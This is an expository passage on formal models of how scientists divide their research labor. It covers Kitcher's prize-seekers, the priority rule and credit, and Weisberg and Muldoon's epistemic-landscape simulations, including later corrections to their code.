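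But competition may never spread the researchers out. If all 100 start on the favored approach, each has a 0.5 percent chance of the prize. A researcher who switched to the long shot alone would have only a 0.1 percent chance, since she can do little without colleagues. So nobody switches, and the community's chance of an answer stays at 50 percent. Kitcher concludes that when a community is too big, self-interest leads to the same poor result as high-minded individual rationality.

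Kitcher suggests that laboratory heads could help, because when one changes approaches, the graduate students move too. He points out that a laboratory with more than sN members, which in this example means more than 30, could bring the long shot to its ceiling by itself. But a much smaller group is enough to start the movement. If six researchers switch together, each has a 0.52 percent chance of the prize, slightly more than before. A seventh would have a 0.59 percent chance if she joined them, compared with 0.53 percent if she stayed. From then on, people have reason to follow one at a time until the community reaches 63 to 37. A group of five would not be enough, because each member would have only a 0.44 percent chance.

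Kitcher concludes that "a certain amount of local autocracy" can make a research community more flexible. The first six chemists need not belong to one laboratory, though. He suggests that perseverance, personal and national loyalty, and devotion to political causes might also improve the division of labor. A few geologists who refused to give up on continental drift, whatever their chances of fame, could have played the same role as the six chemists.

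Blaming the size of the community is a little misleading. Kitcher's s is a share of the workforce, so a field ten times as large needs ten times as many people to bring an approach to its ceiling. If 30 people are enough in a field of any size, researchers in a bigger field leave the favored approach more easily. With 1,000 researchers on that approach, each has a 0.05 percent chance of the prize, while one who switches alone to the long shot has a 0.1 percent chance, so she would switch without waiting for anyone. The problem arises when an approach needs many people before it makes progress and the favored approach isn't crowded enough to drive them away. That is more likely in research that depends on large instruments than in research that one person can do with pencil and paper.

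### Why only the first discoverer gets the credit

Kitcher's chemists compete for a single prize, but he doesn't explain why science rewards researchers this way. The *priority rule* is the custom that the first person to make a discovery gets nearly all the credit. Rubin and Schneider (2021), in *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery*, recount that the sociologist Robert Merton studied the rule in 1957 to understand why otherwise dignified scientists fought so bitterly over who had been first. He thought scientists regard a discovery as the property of whoever made it first, and see anyone else who claims the credit as something like a thief.

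In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, Strevens (2003) treats any scheme of scientific rewards as a way of allocating resources among research programs, and asks which scheme benefits society most. Under the priority rule, as he describes it, scientists receive rewards for what they achieve, not for effort or talent, and only the first discovery of something counts as an achievement.

When rewards depend on success, scientists have to weigh an approach's chance of success against the credit they can expect if it succeeds. As Rubin and Schneider explain Strevens's argument, this is why they don't all join the most promising program. More of them work on it than on the others, but some go elsewhere. A planner might prefer to reward hard work and ability, since a scientist who finishes second may have worked just as hard as the winner. But that reward would be the same on every approach,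 so it would give nobody a reason to leave a crowded one.

The second part of the rule matters when more than one approach can succeed. Strevens argues that rewarding only the first discoverer suits goals where later successes add little. Once one team has found the structure of a molecule, for example, society gains little if another team finds it again. He contrasts such a "winner-confers-all" race with an "additive" case (both terms are from Mayo-Wilson's 2013 class questions on the paper).

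The following example, which uses Kitcher's equal shares and is not one of Strevens's own calculations, shows how the rule can help. There are again 100 researchers, with k = 0.05 and ceilings of 0.5 and 0.3. Under one scheme, every successful approach earns a prize of the same size, which its researchers share. Under the other, only the first success earns a prize, and if both approaches succeed, each is equally likely to be first. The table gives the number of researchers on the favored approach, followed by the community's chance of an answer.

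| How the two outcomes are related | Best allocation | Prize for every success | Prize for the first success only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both approaches cannot succeed | 55 (0.736) | 66 (0.727) | 66 (0.727) |
| The outcomes are independent | 58 (0.611) | 66 (0.609) | 71 (0.604) |
| The long shot succeeds only if the favored approach does | 100 (0.497) | 66 (0.482) | 82 (0.492) |

In the last row, the long shot adds nothing. If every success earns a prize, 34 researchers still choose it, because their rewards don't depend on whether another team has already found the answer. If only the first success earns a prize, they stand to lose half of that reward, and only 18 choose it. The priority rule therefore discourages duplication but doesn't eliminate it.

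Strevens describes the priority rule as well attuned to how closely the successes of different programs are related. The table supports him on the direction of the change, since the best allocation and the allocation under the priority rule both move toward the favored approach as the outcomes overlap more. If every success earns a prize, the split stays at 66 to 34 however much the outcomes overlap.

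When the outcomes are independent, however, the priority rule lowers the chance of an answer by half a percentage point, because it draws still more prize-seekers to a favored approach that already had too many. The problem comes from dividing the prize equally. If each researcher's share instead matched what she added to her approach's chance of success, a prize for every success would put 55 people on the favored approach, and a prize for only the first success would put 56 there, closer to the best number of 58.

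Neither version is clearly closer to real science. Strevens assumes that a successful program earns a fixed amount of prestige, which its members divide according to their contributions. But when 66 people work toward one discovery, their colleagues may struggle to tell who contributed what.

The priority rule also doesn't suit every goal. Suppose the two approaches lead to treatments for different patients, so that a second success is worth as much as the first. With independent outcomes, the expected number of successes is 0.727 if every success earns a prize and 0.715 if only the first one does. The difference is small here, but the priority rule gives researchers a reason to avoid a second success even though society would benefit from it.

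According to Strevens's later paper *Herding and the quest for credit*, if all goes well, scientists explore promising new ideas, ignore unpromising ones, and stop flocking to fashionable ideas that already have too many people working on them. The paper then considers how the priority rule might fail to bring this about.

One possible correction is to give some discoveries more credit than others. In *Mechanisms for (Mis)allocating Scientific Credit*, Kleinberg and Oren examine two common complaints, that some questions earn more credit than they deserve and that some researchers receive a disproportionate share. They show that each of these apparent faults can make a scientific community more productive.

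If the chemists in Kitcher's example earned 43 percent more credit for finding the structure by the long shot, they would divide 55 to 45, which is the community optimum. If the long shot's ceiling were 0.1 instead of 0.3, the prize would have to be three times as large to attract the best number of people. An observer who looked only at the discoveries might call this unfair, since the same structure would earn more credit when someone found it by an unpopular method. The right bonus would also be difficult to set, because whoever set it would need to know the ceilings.

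### Discoveries that need checking

Kitcher's chemists can recognize a correct structure, so once they find it, they have no reason to look again. In many fields, though, the first published result may be wrong, and other scientists find this out only by repeating the work. Such a repetition, called a *replication*, comes second by definition, so it earns no credit under a strict priority rule.

In a 2017 paper that Rubin and Schneider cite, Felipe Romero discusses this disincentive to replicate using the same kind of model as Strevens. The problem is more serious than the overcrowding in Kitcher's example. There, an approach becomes more attractive when few people work on it, because the first to arrive have the prize to themselves. Replication earns no prize, so it stays unattractive even when nobody is doing it. If one in five of the answers in Kitcher's example were wrong but looked right,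 the chance of a correct answer would fall from 0.73 to 0.58, and no prize-seeker would have a reason to check whether the answer was wrong.

Strevens claims only that the priority rule suits cases in which later successes add little. A successful replication often adds a lot, because it gives other scientists reason to rely on the result, so replication often falls outside his claim. But scientists don't use separate rules for discoveries that need checking and those that don't. If they use the priority rule for everything, the community has to fund replication some other way, such as through salaried posts for replicators.

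The rule may also lead scientists to make more errors. Rubin and Schneider mention work by Remco Heesen, who uses the same framework to study how credit encourages scientists to publish early and often. A scientist who spends another month checking her result risks losing the credit to someone who publishes without the extra checking.

### Communities that disagree about what counts as a success

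Everyone in Kitcher's story also agrees on what would count as a solution. This seems reasonable for the structure of a molecule, but less so for whole theories, since chemists may disagree about which successes matter more, as in Kuhn's example of oxygen and phlogiston. A chemist who solved a problem that only one side cared about could expect admiration mainly from that side.

A neglected approach can lose its advantage if only the chemists working on an approach value a success there, which makes the credit proportional to their number. If an approach with n chemists succeeds, each has a 1 in n chance of being the one who made it succeed, but the reward is n times as large. These effects cancel, so a chemist prefers the approach that is more likely to succeed. In the usual example, with 66 chemists on the favored approach and 34 on the long shot, the chances of success are 48 percent and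 25 percent. The 34 therefore switch, and everyone ends up on the favored approach.

The community could also get stuck on the worse approach. If all 100 researchers began on the long shot, it would have a 30 percent chance of success. A researcher who switched alone to the favored approach would have a 2 percent chance of success and no one else paying attention to her work, so she would stay. Competition for credit can then keep the community on whichever approach it started with.

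Real communities are probably somewhere in between. Universities and prize committees also give credit, and they may not share the standards of either side. Kitcher's original argument works better the more scientists depend on recognition from outside their own group. But the argument requires a shared standard of success, and the deepest disagreements in science are often about what that standard should be.

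### Who gets credit for the same discovery

Even when scientists agree about what counts as a discovery, they may not know who made it first. Rubin and Schneider argue that prestige results from many separate decisions by individual scientists, and that Strevens wrongly treats it as something the scientific community hands out as a whole. Each scientist hears about a discovery from someone and associates it with a name. When enough of them associate it with the same person, that person gets the prestige. As a result, scientists who all believe that credit belongs to whoever was first may still give it to somebody else.

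Rubin and Schneider describe several cases in which this happened. The best-known computer model of how neighborhoods become segregated is named after the economist Thomas Schelling, although James Sakoda had developed a more general version earlier. Schelling later wrote a book that reached a much wider audience. In 1935 Grete Hermann found a flaw in John von Neumann's supposed proof that no deterministic theory could underlie quantum mechanics, but few physicists noticed. John Bell found the flaw independently in the 1960s, when more physicists were interested, and got the credit.

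To study how often this might happen, Rubin and Schneider simulated networks of 100 scientists. New scientists tend to form links with colleagues who already have many, so the oldest members are usually the best connected. Two scientists independently make the same discovery. The others learn of it one at a time from whoever is closest to them in the network, and credit the person they hear about. If at least two-thirds of the community credit the same discoverer, that scientist wins the prestige. Otherwise the contest is a tie. Older scientists won more often because news of their work traveled faster.

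The simulation then divides the scientists into two social groups of equal ability, one of which starts entering the field later. When a member of each group makes the same discovery, the established group's member wins about 42 percent of the time, the newer group's member wins about 17 percent of the time, and the rest are ties.

This advantage did not always last. Rubin and Schneider let old scientists retire and new ones replace them, and gave scientists some preference for links within their own group. When the newer group grew to half of the population, the established group's advantage soon disappeared and even reversed for a while. When the newer group made up only 10 percent of the population and the preference for one's own group was strong, the advantage could persist indefinitely, even after that group had reached its proportional share of the field.

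Strevens thinks the priority rule is fair because it rewards scientists in proportion to what they contribute to society. Rubin and Schneider's simulation gives good reason to doubt this, since equally able people in it receive unequal credit for identical work. It also challenges his claim about the division of labor, because a scientist who expects others to overlook her work in one program may choose another, even if she would be more useful in the first.

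They test this with two research programs. If n people work on the first and m on the second, the programs succeed with probabilities

s1 = n/(n + 10) and s2 = m/(m + 50)

With 100 scientists and independent outcomes, the best division is 70 to 30, and the simulated community starts there. New scientists then choose a program based on its chance of success and how often people from their own group have recently received credit in it. The community quickly moves away from the best division, whether the preference for one's own group is weak or strong.

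The damage may be smaller than this suggests, however. Rubin and Schneider measure how many people are in the wrong program, not how much the community's chance of a discovery falls. The chance of at least one success is

1 − 500/((n + 10)(m + 50))

which is 92.2 percent at the best division. If 20 people move in either direction, it falls only to 91.7 percent. Even with everyone in the first program it is 90.9 percent. The loss becomes large only if most scientists crowd into the weaker program, and with everyone there the chance is 67 percent. In this example, the unfairness to individual scientists seems a more serious problem than the loss of discoveries.

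Unequal credit might improve the division of labor in some cases. Rubin and Schneider suggest that less established scientists may choose a less promising program because they are more likely to receive recognition there. They present this as a source of inefficiency, which it would be if the community began at the best division, but Kitcher's prize-seekers begin with 11 too many people on the favored approach. If 11 of them left because others there would take the credit, the community would reach its optimum. This would be a poor reason to tolerate the unfairness, since a bonus for work on the less promising approach could achieve the same result without it.

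Rubin and Schneider show that the priority rule can produce a worse division of labor than Strevens expects, but they don't compare it with other ways of giving credit or identify a better rule. Any reward that depends on reputation might have similar problems, because reputation also spreads through networks of colleagues.

### What scientists lose by finishing second

How much credit the second team receives is partly a factual question. Stein (2021) examined it in a doctoral thesis chapter written with Ryan Hill, using data from structural biology. Structural biologists work out the shapes of proteins and other large molecules, which is much like the search for VIM. They deposit their results in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. Because the archive records discoveries in a standard form, Stein and Hill could identify separate teams that had raced to find the same structure and compare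 what happened to the winners and losers.

Scientists who lost a race received less attention than the winners, but they still received some. Much of the difference in citations came from which journals published the papers, which suggests that editors and reviewers strongly influence who gets the credit. Losing a race had only modest effects on a scientist's career.

This puts real credit somewhere between the two schemes in the table above. With independent outcomes, 66 people work on the favored approach if every success earns a prize, and 71 if only the first does. If the second team receives part of the credit, the number should fall between 66 and 71. Scientists' beliefs about credit also matter, because they choose their projects before they know how a race will end. Structural biologists tend to overestimate the loss from finishing second, so they may behave as though the priority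 rule were stricter than it is.

This evidence is a limited test of Strevens's argument, because two teams racing to find the same structure may well be using the same approach. Their experience is a good guide to how much a team loses by finishing second, but it doesn't show whether fear of losing leads scientists to try a different approach.

Competition may also affect how carefully scientists work. Another chapter of Stein's thesis, also written with Hill, is about the risk that scientists rush contested projects to avoid losing the race. Its comparison group is scientists whose jobs make them less concerned with publication and priority. If competition for credit causes the rushing, these scientists should rush less on similar projects.

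Kitcher's model leaves out this effect because R(n) depends only on how many people work on an approach. If rivals make one another hurry, each additional researcher may lower the quality of everyone's work as well as their share of the prize. The loss of quality would be greatest in the favored approach, which has the most rivals. A community could then have nearly the right number of people on each approach and still get less reliable answers from the one it trusts most.

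## Searching when nobody knows where the good approaches lie

Kitcher's prize-seekers divide themselves well because each knows how many colleagues are working on each approach and how much one more researcher would contribute to it. Muldoon and Weisberg doubt that real scientists know either. They grant that everyone may know what everyone else is doing in a small, close-knit field, such as the race to find the structure of DNA. But most fields have too many scientists in too many places for that, and people hear mainly about work in their own laboratory, in nearby ones, and by colleagues they already know.

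Their doubt about the odds is more philosophical. An approach either rests on good assumptions or it doesn't, so a ceiling of 0.25 cannot mean that it would succeed in a quarter of the communities that tried it. Phlogiston chemistry never had a chance of revealing how chemicals react, while the biologists who thought that genes consist of DNA were right from the start. Muldoon and Weisberg conclude that any ceiling between zero and one must be a bet, and that scientists will bet differently unless something brings their opinions together. A field's past successes and failures might persuade scientists that one approach is more promising than another, but are unlikely to lead them all to the same return function.

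Even so, a planner like Kitcher's monarch could allocate researchers according to the best available estimates. This is harder for a community without a planner, where each scientist acts on her own estimate.

### Scientists who see only part of their field

Muldoon and Weisberg tested both assumptions with an *agent-based model*, a computer simulation in which each simulated scientist makes its own decisions and the modeler watches what the whole group does. Each scientist chooses between two projects with the same ceiling, one easier than the other. A project's chance of success is

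P = K/(1 + e^(−rN))

where K is the ceiling, N is the number of scientists on the project, and r is its easiness. An easier project needs fewer people to get close to its ceiling. The formula gives a project half its ceiling before anyone works on it, which is odd, but the scientists consider only how much they would add. Their reward is proportional to that addition, which is one of the schemes Strevens discusses.

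The simulation scatters 500 scientists over a square of 35 by 35 units that wraps around at its edges. The distance between two scientists represents how hard it is for them to communicate. Each scientist sees what colleagues within a certain radius are working on, works out how much they would add to each project, and joins the one where they would add more. The scientists choose one at a time, in random order, and go through ten rounds so that the allocation can settle.

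With a radius of about 24 units, all the scientists can see each other, and the simulation reproduces the earlier results. A small community works only on the easier project. As it grows, some scientists move to the harder one, and eventually most of them work on it, as happens with the slower, less promising approach in Kitcher's model.

When Muldoon and Weisberg reduced the radius, scientists moved back to the easier project. At 12 units or less, most of the 500 scientists worked on it, although most should have worked on the harder one. Below 7 units, nobody worked on the harder project.

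Suppose r is 0.03 for the easier project and 0.02 for the harder one, the values Muldoon and Weisberg use in their next test. The best allocation is then about 208 scientists on the easier project and 292 on the harder one. But if all 500 start on the easier project and each can see only 40 colleagues, none of them ever moves. Each calculates that it adds 0.53 percent of the ceiling where it is and would add 0.50 percent on the harder project, when in fact it adds about a millionth of a percent where it is.

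Unlike real scientists, these scientists act as if the colleagues they cannot see do not exist. Muldoon and Weisberg consider letting each scientist treat the colleagues they can see as a sample of the whole field, but doubt this would help. People talk mostly to others with similar interests, so the sample would be biased. A scientist would also need to know the size of the field to convert the sample's proportions into head counts, and membership lists and conference attendance are poor guides to its size.

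The first objection seems much stronger than the second. In the example above, suppose every scientist has an unbiased sample but thinks the field has 250 members instead of 500. About 218 scientists then choose the easier project, only ten more than the best number, so a rough idea of a field's size may be good enough. A biased sample is harder to correct, because a scientist whose contacts all work on the favored approach may not realize that these contacts are unusual.

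In their next test, Muldoon and Weisberg let scientists see the whole field but disagree about how easy the projects are. Each scientist's estimates of r were drawn at random around the true values of 0.02 and 0.03. When the estimates had a standard deviation of 0.005, 1 percent of the 500 scientists ended up on the wrong project. This rose to 2.5 percent at 0.01 and to 7 percent at 0.02, which is as large as the harder project's true value. When the easier project was made easier still, with an r of 0.06, nearly 12 percent ended up on the wrong project at the largest level of disagreement. In all these cases, too many scientists chose the easier project. In a community of only 50, even a small disagreement led about 17 percent too many to choose the harder project.

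Muldoon and Weisberg call the misallocation considerable, but they measure it in misplaced scientists rather than lost discoveries. By their formula, moving 7 percent of the 500 scientists from the harder project to the easier one lowers the projects' combined chance of success by less than a fifth of one percent of the ceiling, and the same is true of the 12 percent. With 500 scientists, both projects are so close to their ceilings that a few dozen misplaced people hardly matter. Leaving the harder project empty is far worse, because with no scientists its chance of success is only half its ceiling. Scientists' limited view of the field is therefore a more serious problem for Kitcher and Strevens than disagreement about the odds, at least in communities of this size.

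The two problems can also partly cancel. When scientists both disagreed and saw less of the field, the allocation at first got worse than under either problem alone. But it improved at radii between 9 and 5 units, because some scientists wrongly thought the harder project was easy and joined it. Differences in scientists' mistakes can therefore lead a community to a reasonable division of labor.

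Muldoon and Weisberg argue, without reporting a simulation, that the priority rule would make the crowding worse. If scientists with limited information already favor the project with greater potential, a rule that pushes them further toward it may leave nobody on the other one. As a remedy, they propose a different kind of model, in which scientists start out knowing almost nothing and choose what to do next as results come in.

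### A map of possible approaches

*Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* presents such a model. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agent-Based Modeling in the Philosophy of Science* (2023) lists it among the works that brought agent-based models into the philosophy of science between 2007 and 2010. The landscape idea comes from biology. In 1932 the geneticist Sewall Wright pictured possible combinations of genes as points on a map, with each point's height representing that combination's fitness.

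The model also describes a different kind of research from the search for VIM, which ends with the first success. Weisberg and Muldoon think most science is more like the work on artificial DNA in the early 2000s, in which several groups produced valuable results and none of those results ended research on the topic. One group made new building blocks that worked like the natural ones, another built them into a strand of DNA, and a third used computers to study how stable they were.

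Their landscape represents one such topic, about as broad as the subject of a specialized conference. It is a grid of 101 by 101 squares, or "patches", and each of the 10,201 patches is a possible approach. Neighboring patches are approaches that differ only slightly, such as two studies of children's pretend play that use different toys. A scientist who leaves the grid on one side comes back on the opposite side, so no approach is at an edge.

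The height of each patch is the significance of its approach. Most of the map is flat, with a significance of zero, but it has two smooth hills that cover about a fifth of the grid, judging by figures in *Epistemic landscapes, optimal search and the division of cognitive labor*. Weisberg and Muldoon chose hills because they think promising approaches usually resemble one another, and chose two because a topic usually has more than one group of them. Real approaches differ in far more than two respects, and Weisberg and Muldoon acknowledge that a more realistic map would have many more dimensions and probably more peaks.

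Nobody sees this map in advance. A scientist learns how significant an approach is by visiting its patch, and a visit always reveals the truth. This makes research much easier than it really is:

- Research costs nothing, and every scientist can move in every cycle of the simulation.
- A significant approach takes no longer to investigate than a worthless one.
- The hundredth visitor to a patch finds as much significance there as the first.
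- All scientists agree about what is significant.

Kitcher's return functions don't apply to this map, because one competent visit to a patch is enough to learn what that approach has to offer. Extra researchers are useful only because they can visit other patches. The community has to find good approaches, whereas in Kitcher's model it already knows the approaches and has to assign researchers to them.

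Weisberg and Muldoon measure success by how many cycles pass before scientists have reached both peaks, and by "epistemic progress", the share of patches with nonzero significance that scientists have visited.

### Three rules for choosing the next approach

The simulated scientists start at random places on the flat ground. They differ only in the rule they use to choose their next patch.

A *control* works as if it were the only scientist. In each cycle it does the following:

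1. It moves one patch forward in the direction it is facing.
2. If the new patch is more significant than the last one, it moves forward again.
3. If the two patches are equally significant, it usually stays where it is until the next cycle. With a probability of 2 percent, it turns in a random direction and moves one patch.
4. If the new patch is less significant, it goes back and turns in a random direction.

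Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson point out that the published wording is ambiguous, and these steps follow their reading. Suppose a control is facing east, and the patches ahead have heights of 0, 50, 53 and 51. In the first cycle it moves onto the 0, finds no change in height, and stays there. In the second it reaches the 50, which is higher, so it goes on to the 53. In the third it tries the 51, goes back to the 53, and turns. It tries one direction after another until one leads uphill, and then it climbs. Once it reaches the peak, every step leads down, so it keeps stepping off and coming back.

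*Followers* and *mavericks* also use what others have learned. Every scientist marks each patch it visits, and the mark roughly represents a publication. A follower or maverick can see the marks on the eight patches around it, whoever left them.

A follower prefers approaches that somebody has already tried:

1. If nobody has visited any of the eight neighboring patches, it moves to one of them at random.
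2. If somebody has, and a visited neighbor is more significant than the follower's own patch, it moves to the best visited neighbor.
3. If no visited neighbor is better, it moves to an unvisited one. If there are none left, it stops.

A follower might, for example, be on a patch with a height of 50, next to a 54 that a colleague has visited and a 57 that nobody has tried. The follower moves to the 54. If no visited patch nearby is higher, it then has to try an unvisited one without knowing its height. If that patch turns out to be a 52, the follower returns to the 54 in the next cycle and tries again. It may eventually reach the 57, but only after it has run out of higher patches that others have visited.

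A maverick avoids what others have tried:

1. If its patch is less significant than the one it came from, it goes back and turns in a random direction.
2. Otherwise it moves to an unvisited neighbor, choosing at random if there are several.
3. If there are no unvisited neighbors, it moves to one that is more significant than its own patch. If there are none, it stops.

Suppose a maverick has just moved from flat ground to the same patch, with a height of 50. It ignores the visited 54 and picks an unvisited neighbor, say the 57. That is an improvement, so it picks another unvisited patch. If this one has a height of 55, the maverick goes back to the 57 and chooses again, avoiding the 55, which is now marked as visited. Other mavericks will also avoid the 55 as long as they have unvisited patches beside them, so they don't repeat the failed attempt.

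The maverick rule resembles the advice to work where you would add most, since mavericks avoid patches that somebody has already explored. But a maverick needs to know only about the eight patches around it, while Kitcher's researchers need to know the return functions and how all researchers are divided among the approaches.

### What the simulations found

Weisberg and Muldoon first tested each rule in communities where every scientist followed it. They repeated the search for the two peaks 100 times for each community size. The table gives their published figures.

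| Rule | Runs in which 10 scientists found both peaks | Average time in those runs | Share of significant approaches that 400 scientists explored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 95% | 6,075 cycles | 0.24 after 500 cycles |
| Follower | 0% | none succeeded | 0.17 after 1,000 cycles |
| Maverick | 99% | 80 cycles | 0.90 after 200 cycles |

Weisberg and Muldoon suggest thinking of a cycle as a day of research. Ten controls would then need almost 17 years on average to find both peaks, and ten mavericks less than three months. The controls' times depended heavily on luck. Their successful runs took between 553 and 43,004 cycles, and half took no more than 2,553. In the other five runs, the controls had apparently all settled on one peak and would never have left it to look for the other.

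With 20 controls, every run found both peaks, and the median time fell by half. Beyond about 30, each additional ten made less difference. The share of significant approaches that controls explored rose steadily with their number, and Weisberg reports that this held when he and his students changed the number, size and position of the hills. But even 400 controls needed 10,000 cycles to explore 69 percent of the significant approaches, while 400 mavericks explored more than that in 200 cycles.

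Followers did badly in groups of every size. Only 3 percent of the groups of ten found even one peak. Groups of 200 found at least one peak in 60 percent of runs and both in 12 percent. Successful runs took only 56 cycles on average, which suggests that some followers happened to start beside the hills. Weisberg and Muldoon traced the paths of individual followers and found that most of those who started far from a hill never came near one, but circled around their own trails or one another's. Some followers who reached a hill got stuck partway up.

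Weisberg and Muldoon conclude from this comparison that learning from colleagues can help or hurt, depending on how scientists use what they learn. Followers and mavericks saw the same marks, but the followers did worse than controls who saw none, and the mavericks did much better.

However, a group can do well on one measure of success and poorly on the other. Ten mavericks nearly always found both peaks, but they explored only 10 percent of the significant approaches in 200 cycles and 12 percent in 500, because they climbed so efficiently that they reached the peaks before seeing much of the slopes. A hundred mavericks explored 55 percent in 200 cycles. A few mavericks may therefore be enough to find the best approach, but learning about all the good ones takes many more.

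### Adding mavericks to a community of followers

Real research communities contain both cautious and adventurous people, so Weisberg and Muldoon also simulated communities with both followers and mavericks. When they added one maverick to 400 followers, the share of significant approaches explored rose by 0.02 on average, and the community visited 232 more patches of all kinds. Adding another follower instead made no significant difference.

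Ten mavericks had a larger effect. They raised the share explored from 0.17 to 0.28 in a community of 400 followers, and from 0.07 to 0.15 in a community of 100. The paper reports these as increases of 165 and 214 percent, but those figures are the new values as percentages of the old ones. The actual increases are about 65 and 114 percent. The 0.17 comes from runs of 1,000 cycles and the 0.28 from runs of 500, but this probably matters little because communities of followers stop making progress early.

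Mavericks could raise the total by exploring patches themselves. Weisberg and Muldoon argue that they also stimulate the followers, by leaving trails that lead stranded followers to better patches. Their evidence is that ten mavericks added 0.11 to the larger community but only 0.08 to the smaller one. If the whole gain came from the mavericks' own exploration, they reason, it should be about the same in both communities, or slightly smaller in the larger one, where more followers had already explored.

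The published figures give this argument too little support. Ten mavericks on their own explore 0.12 of the significant approaches in 500 cycles, slightly more than they added to either community, so they could account for the whole gain without any help from the followers. A single maverick could likewise have visited most of the 232 extra patches itself, since it can visit a new patch in every cycle and the run lasted 1,000 cycles.

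Another experiment gives better evidence of stimulation. Weisberg and Muldoon kept the community at 400 scientists, replaced some followers with mavericks, and counted every patch visited, including the worthless ones. Replacing between 2 and 10 percent of the followers tripled and then quadrupled the number of patches visited in 500 cycles. A community with 40 percent mavericks visited about nine-tenths of the map. Weisberg and Muldoon attribute most of the increase to the followers, because mavericks soon settle on the peaks and stop exploring. But they did not count the two groups' visits separately, so the results don't confirm this explanation.

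### The cost of being a maverick

*Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* ends by recommending a mixed community, with many followers and a few mavericks. The simulations alone do not support this, because replacing every follower with a maverick gives the best result. Thoma therefore takes the model to suggest that all scientists should explore novel approaches.

Weisberg and Muldoon argue from this result to a mixed community by adding the premise that a maverick needs more resources than a follower. Followers can borrow their neighbors' techniques, equipment and background research. Mavericks avoid what their neighbors have done, so they have to develop more themselves, and this may also hurt their careers. A community with limited resources might then do best with a few mavericks to find new approaches and many followers to explore them in detail.

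The premise is plausible, but the simulations cannot test it because the model assigns no cost to research. Aydinonat, Reijula and Ylikoski (2020) observe in *Argumentative Landscapes* that philosophers often use a model as one premise among several, and that their conclusion may go beyond what the model can establish, as it does here. Weisberg and Muldoon call their conclusion tentative and give no best ratio of mavericks to followers, because without much more detail in the model, "it is hard to say exactly what the optimum balance should be".

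Their figures suggest that a modest difference in cost is not enough to justify hiring mostly followers. If a maverick costs four times as much as a follower, a community can have 100 mavericks for the price of 400 followers. The mavericks explore 55 percent of the significant approaches in 200 cycles, while the followers explore 17 percent in 1,000. If a maverick costs forty times as much, the same money pays for only ten mavericks, who explore about 12 percent, less than the followers do.

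Weisberg later tested the premise himself by giving the community a fixed stock of resources, from which each follower used one unit per cycle and each maverick used ten. In most cases a community of only mavericks still made the most progress, although it ran out of resources much sooner. Weisberg and his students had expected a mixed community to do best. A mixture did better only when resources were so scarce that an all-maverick community could work for only about 25 cycles, and even then the best mixture contained more mavericks than they had expected. Weisberg concludes that mavericks' greater use of resources cannot be the whole reason why real communities contain both kinds of scientist.

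Weisberg and Muldoon also argue that followers do necessary routine work, such as filling in the details of an established theory and searching the unpromising parts of the map in case something significant is hidden there. This may well be true of real science, where measuring a known constant more precisely is useful. But the model has no task at which followers are better. In the simulations, a second visit to a patch adds nothing to either measure of progress, and Weisberg reports that mavericks cover more of the map, including its worthless parts, than the same number of followers.

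The case for a mixed community depends on how badly followers search without help, which the published results may exaggerate. The rule as published gives a follower on flat ground no reason to return to a patch that is no better than its own, but most of the simulated followers circled around their own trails. Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson later found errors in the code for both followers and controls.

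## Checks and rebuilds of the landscape model

Both errors affected what the simulated scientists did on flat ground. In *Epistemic landscapes, optimal search and the division of cognitive labor*, Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson compared the published rules with the original code. A control should cross flat ground in a nearly straight line under the published rule, but in the code it stood still 98 percent of the time and otherwise took one step in a random direction.

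The followers' error was a single wrong comparison operator. The published rule sends a follower to a visited neighboring patch only if that patch is more significant than its own, but the code tested for "greater than or equal". Suppose a follower on empty flat ground steps one patch east. Its only visited neighbor is now the patch it just left. Both patches have zero significance, so the test succeeds and the follower goes back. The same test then sends it east again, and it steps between the two patches for the rest of the run.

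In the original runs, groups of followers found the peaks quickly or not at all, because a follower usually had to start at the foot of a hill to climb it.

### What the corrected rules do

After Alexander and colleagues repaired the code, ten controls found both peaks in every run, taking 107 steps on average, compared with 6,075 with the original code. Ten followers found both peaks in 79 percent of runs, up from none, and ten mavericks did so in 75 percent.

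They also tried a new rule, the *swarm*, modeled on flocks of birds and schools of fish. A swarm scientist walks straight ahead and swerves when a colleague in front comes too close. In the "flocking" version, it also turns to match the direction of colleagues a little farther away. In the "repelling" version, it only keeps its distance. At each step on a hill, a swarm scientist has a 3 percent chance of guessing the direction of the nearest peak in the flocking version and a 1.5 percent chance in the repelling version. The table shows how communities of 100 did when everyone followed the same rule.

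| Rule | Significant area explored after 200 steps | After 500 steps | Median steps to find both peaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follower | 23% | 23% | 52 |
| Maverick | 37% | 37% | 54 |
| Control | 67% | 74% | 41 |
| Flocking swarm | 81% | 98% | 57 |
| Repelling swarm | 86% | 99% | 37 |

Controls, who ignore their colleagues, now explored almost twice as much as mavericks and found the peaks sooner. Weisberg and Muldoon had taken the mavericks' lead over the controls as evidence that scientists can gain from knowing what others have tried, but the mavericks had led because the controls were standing still. The mavericks also explored less than the 55 percent that Weisberg and Muldoon had reported for a community of 100, although Alexander and colleagues reported no error in the maverick rule.

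The swarms' lead in area explored is harder to interpret, because controls, followers and mavericks stay at a peak once they find it, while swarm scientists keep moving and collecting new patches. Alexander and colleagues say in a note that comparing the two groups on this measure is probably not meaningful. The times to find both peaks can be compared, and on that measure the repelling swarm beats the controls by only four steps, with the help of its flashes of insight. Still, everyone in the repelling swarm follows one rule, and it does at least as well as any other community in the table.

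Alexander and colleagues also used the repaired code to test whether mavericks stimulate followers. They added 10 to 50 mavericks to communities of 100 to 400 followers, ran each community for 1,000 steps, and counted the two groups' discoveries separately. A hundred followers explored 23 percent of the significant area on their own and 21 percent with 50 mavericks among them. In the larger communities, the followers' share hardly changed. The gain from adding mavericks therefore came entirely from the mavericks' own exploration.

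If anything, followers hindered the mavericks' exploration. Fifty mavericks explored 19 percent of the significant area alongside 100 followers, but only 12 percent alongside 400. One would expect this, since mavericks avoid visited patches and more followers leave fewer patches unvisited.

### A replication that kept the error

Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2018), in *Epistemic Landscapes Reloaded*, rewrote the model in a different programming language, FreePascal, to check whether the original results depended on the software, and got much the same results. Mavericks came first, controls second and followers a distant third, and 400 mavericks explored almost 80 percent of the significant area in 200 cycles.

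Their replication followed the original code, including its "greater than or equal" test. It therefore confirms that the first program calculated correctly, but it could not show that the program implemented the published rule, because two programs with the same mistaken instruction will produce matching results.

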